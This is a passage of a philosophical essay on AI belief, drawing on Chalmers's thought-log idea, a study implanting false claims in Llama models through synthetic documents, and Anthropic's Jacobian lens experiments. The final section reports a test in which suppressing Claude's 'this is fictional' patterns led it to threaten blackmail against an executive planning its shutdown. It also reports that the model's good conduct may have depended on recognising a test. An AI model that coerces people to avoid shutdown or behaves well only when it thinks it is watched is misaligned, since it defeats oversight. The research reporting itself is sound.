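Finding how a model marks truth would not tell us everything it believes and wants. Chalmers proposes a research programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. He argues that a list of a system's active concepts isn't enough, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether it was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

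The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win. The list would have to be selective, since a system might have endless trivial beliefs, such as that there are fewer than 127 planets.

Chalmers takes the idea partly from Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson had set a similar problem but allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Chalmers applies the problem to AI systems, starting from facts about a system's computations and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

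To infer beliefs from those facts, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers says most theories appeal to information, use or both. On an information theory, a state represents cats if it normally occurs when there are cats around. On a use theory, it represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. He thinks information works better for perception and use works better for abstract ideas such as democracy, and his own theory combines them. Researchers use probes to look for information and interventions to test for use, so neither method is likely to be enough alone.

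If Putnam was right that what "water" means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, then the content of a model's states also depends partly on the model's surroundings. Chalmers suggests that researchers could include those surroundings in the interpretation or restrict it to narrow content, which depends only on the model's internal states. They would usually lose little with the narrow option, for example by logging "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

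None of this commits Chalmers to representationalism. He says a system can have beliefs even if it has no sentences in its head and isn't built around beliefs and desires. He also allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

Current methods are far from producing a thought log. A standard probe tests for one proposition at a time, and researchers need to know the right answers to train it. It is also unclear how to build a probe for goals. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed some of what the model did with the proposition, but it is hard to say whether it changed what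 the model believed.

### Teaching a model something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe false claims that researchers have implanted in them. They used 24 claims of four kinds. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were about earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a contract. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

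They tried to implant each claim in three ways. They placed persuasive instructions before the conversation, edited the parts of the network that seem to hold a fact, or trained the model further on invented documents that treated the claim as true. The training used 40,000 of these documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of the tests used Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B.

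Some tests measured whether the model applied the claim in other tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write a program for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. In other tests, the researchers put the model under pressure by telling it that its recent training had included something false and asking what it really believed, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

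Editing the network worked badly throughout. The table compares the other two methods.

| Test | Instructions | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the claim in related tasks | Usually, except for the most blatant claims | Usually, except for the most blatant claims |
| Keeps to it under pressure | Often gives it up | Usually keeps to it, except for some blatant claims |
| Ordinary truth probe classes it as true | Usually, except for the most blatant claims | Usually, except for the most blatant claims |
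| A stricter probe can tell it from genuine knowledge | Yes | Yes, except for most of the claims about events |

After Slocum and colleagues taught a model the false law of gravity, it even gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Results like this depended heavily on the variety of the training documents. When the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required it to connect the claim with other things. For Schwitzgebel, the model trained on varied documents would be much closer to having a belief*, and he could say so without knowing anything about its activations.

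The scores may make the models look a little more consistent than they were. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true fact or the false one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

### When the tests disagree

The models that received only instructions show that an internal test can be less reliable than a behavioral one. The ordinary probe classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, as if the model's beliefs had changed. But when someone challenged the claims, the model often dropped them. Perhaps the probe was detecting what the model took to be true for the conversation, as an actor keeps track of what is true in a play. Chalmers distinguishes believing from supposing for this sort of reason, and a representationalist who relied on the probe would have confused the two.

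With the invented documents, the disagreement could go the other way. To make the stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and combined them with 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They tested the probe on each of these 60 subjects after training it on the other 59. The probe missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. But it detected the subtle technical errors, even though models trained on such claims usually defended them.

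A model that has learned the false claim about Roman concrete gives the claim when asked, uses it in related tasks and defends it in an argument. But the stricter probe can distinguish the model's activations for this claim from those for things it learned in the ordinary way. Does the model believe the claim?

A representationalist needs to know what the probe detects. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded partly to how normal a statement was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the model may simply have stored the claim as surprising. It could still believe the claim, just as people still believe facts that they remember finding astonishing. But the probe also responded to features that are active for hypothetical situations. If the model has stored the claim as a supposition, a representationalist could reasonably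 deny that the model believes it, however well the model argues. Researchers could test these explanations by suppressing the feature that marks the claim as hypothetical and seeing whether the model uses the claim any differently.

For a superficialist or an I/O functionalist, if a model would treat a claim as true in every possible situation, nothing the stricter probe finds could show that it lacks the belief. But researchers have tested only a few situations, so a difference in the activations is a reason to suspect that the model would abandon the claim in some of the others, and to look for them. Both sides could therefore want the same further experiments, superficialists to learn more about the model's dispositions and representationalists to learn what produces them.

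The example also has a weakness as evidence, because the stricter probe and most of the behavioural tests used different models. The comparison is still reasonable, since Slocum and colleagues report that larger models hold implanted claims at least as deeply as smaller ones, but it does not amount to two tests of a single system.

Behavioural tests sometimes give conflicting results. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated it. A dispositionalist can call this in-between believing, as with Ben and the closed bridge. Moore and Botterill could say that the model has stored both laws and retrieves one or the other depending on the question.

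### Words a model doesn't write

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for internal states that a model can use for many purposes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they describe a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later. To find these patterns, they measured how slight changes at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages:

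> J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The researchers average over many passages because a pattern might lead to a word in one passage for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the pattern for that word was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

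The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. This difference is less surprising given that they had chosen the patterns for their effect on what the model writes.

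The experiments on reasoning are more informative about belief. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, the model answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the model's internal pattern for it is active before the model answers. If researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answers "6". Similarly, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. If the model had kept a separate representation of the country for each question, one swap would not have changed all four answers.

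This is good evidence for representationalists' long-standing claim about beliefs that a single representation can serve as a premise in many different inferences. It also fits Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. But "spider" is a concept, not a proposition, so the method doesn't yet supply entries for Chalmers's thought log. These patterns are also active only while the model is processing a particular text, which makes them more like passing thoughts than lasting beliefs. The model's lasting information about ants is in its weights, and without that information the swap couldn't have led the model to answer "6".

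In another swap, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But, puzzlingly, when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.

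No single answer about what the model believes fits all of this behaviour. A dispositionalist can say that the model partly fits the pattern for each belief, and a representationalist can explain why. The model apparently has more than one representation of the language, and the swap altered the one it uses to answer questions but not the one it uses to write. This explanation may not settle which representation is the belief. Someone might choose the one the model reasons with, because reasoning is central to belief. But we would be just as unsure what a person believed if they spoke perfect Spanish to a neighbour while insisting that the neighbour was French.

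The researchers also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail. It played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened him. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, although it hadn't mentioned either idea. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail some of the time.

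A representationalist might say that the model had believed all along that the situation was staged. A surface theorist can settle that question without the activations, but has good reason to care about them, because they suggest that the model's good behaviour depended on the test looking like a test. Suppressing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so a better check would be to make the emails more convincing and see whether the threats return, which would again be a test of behaviour.
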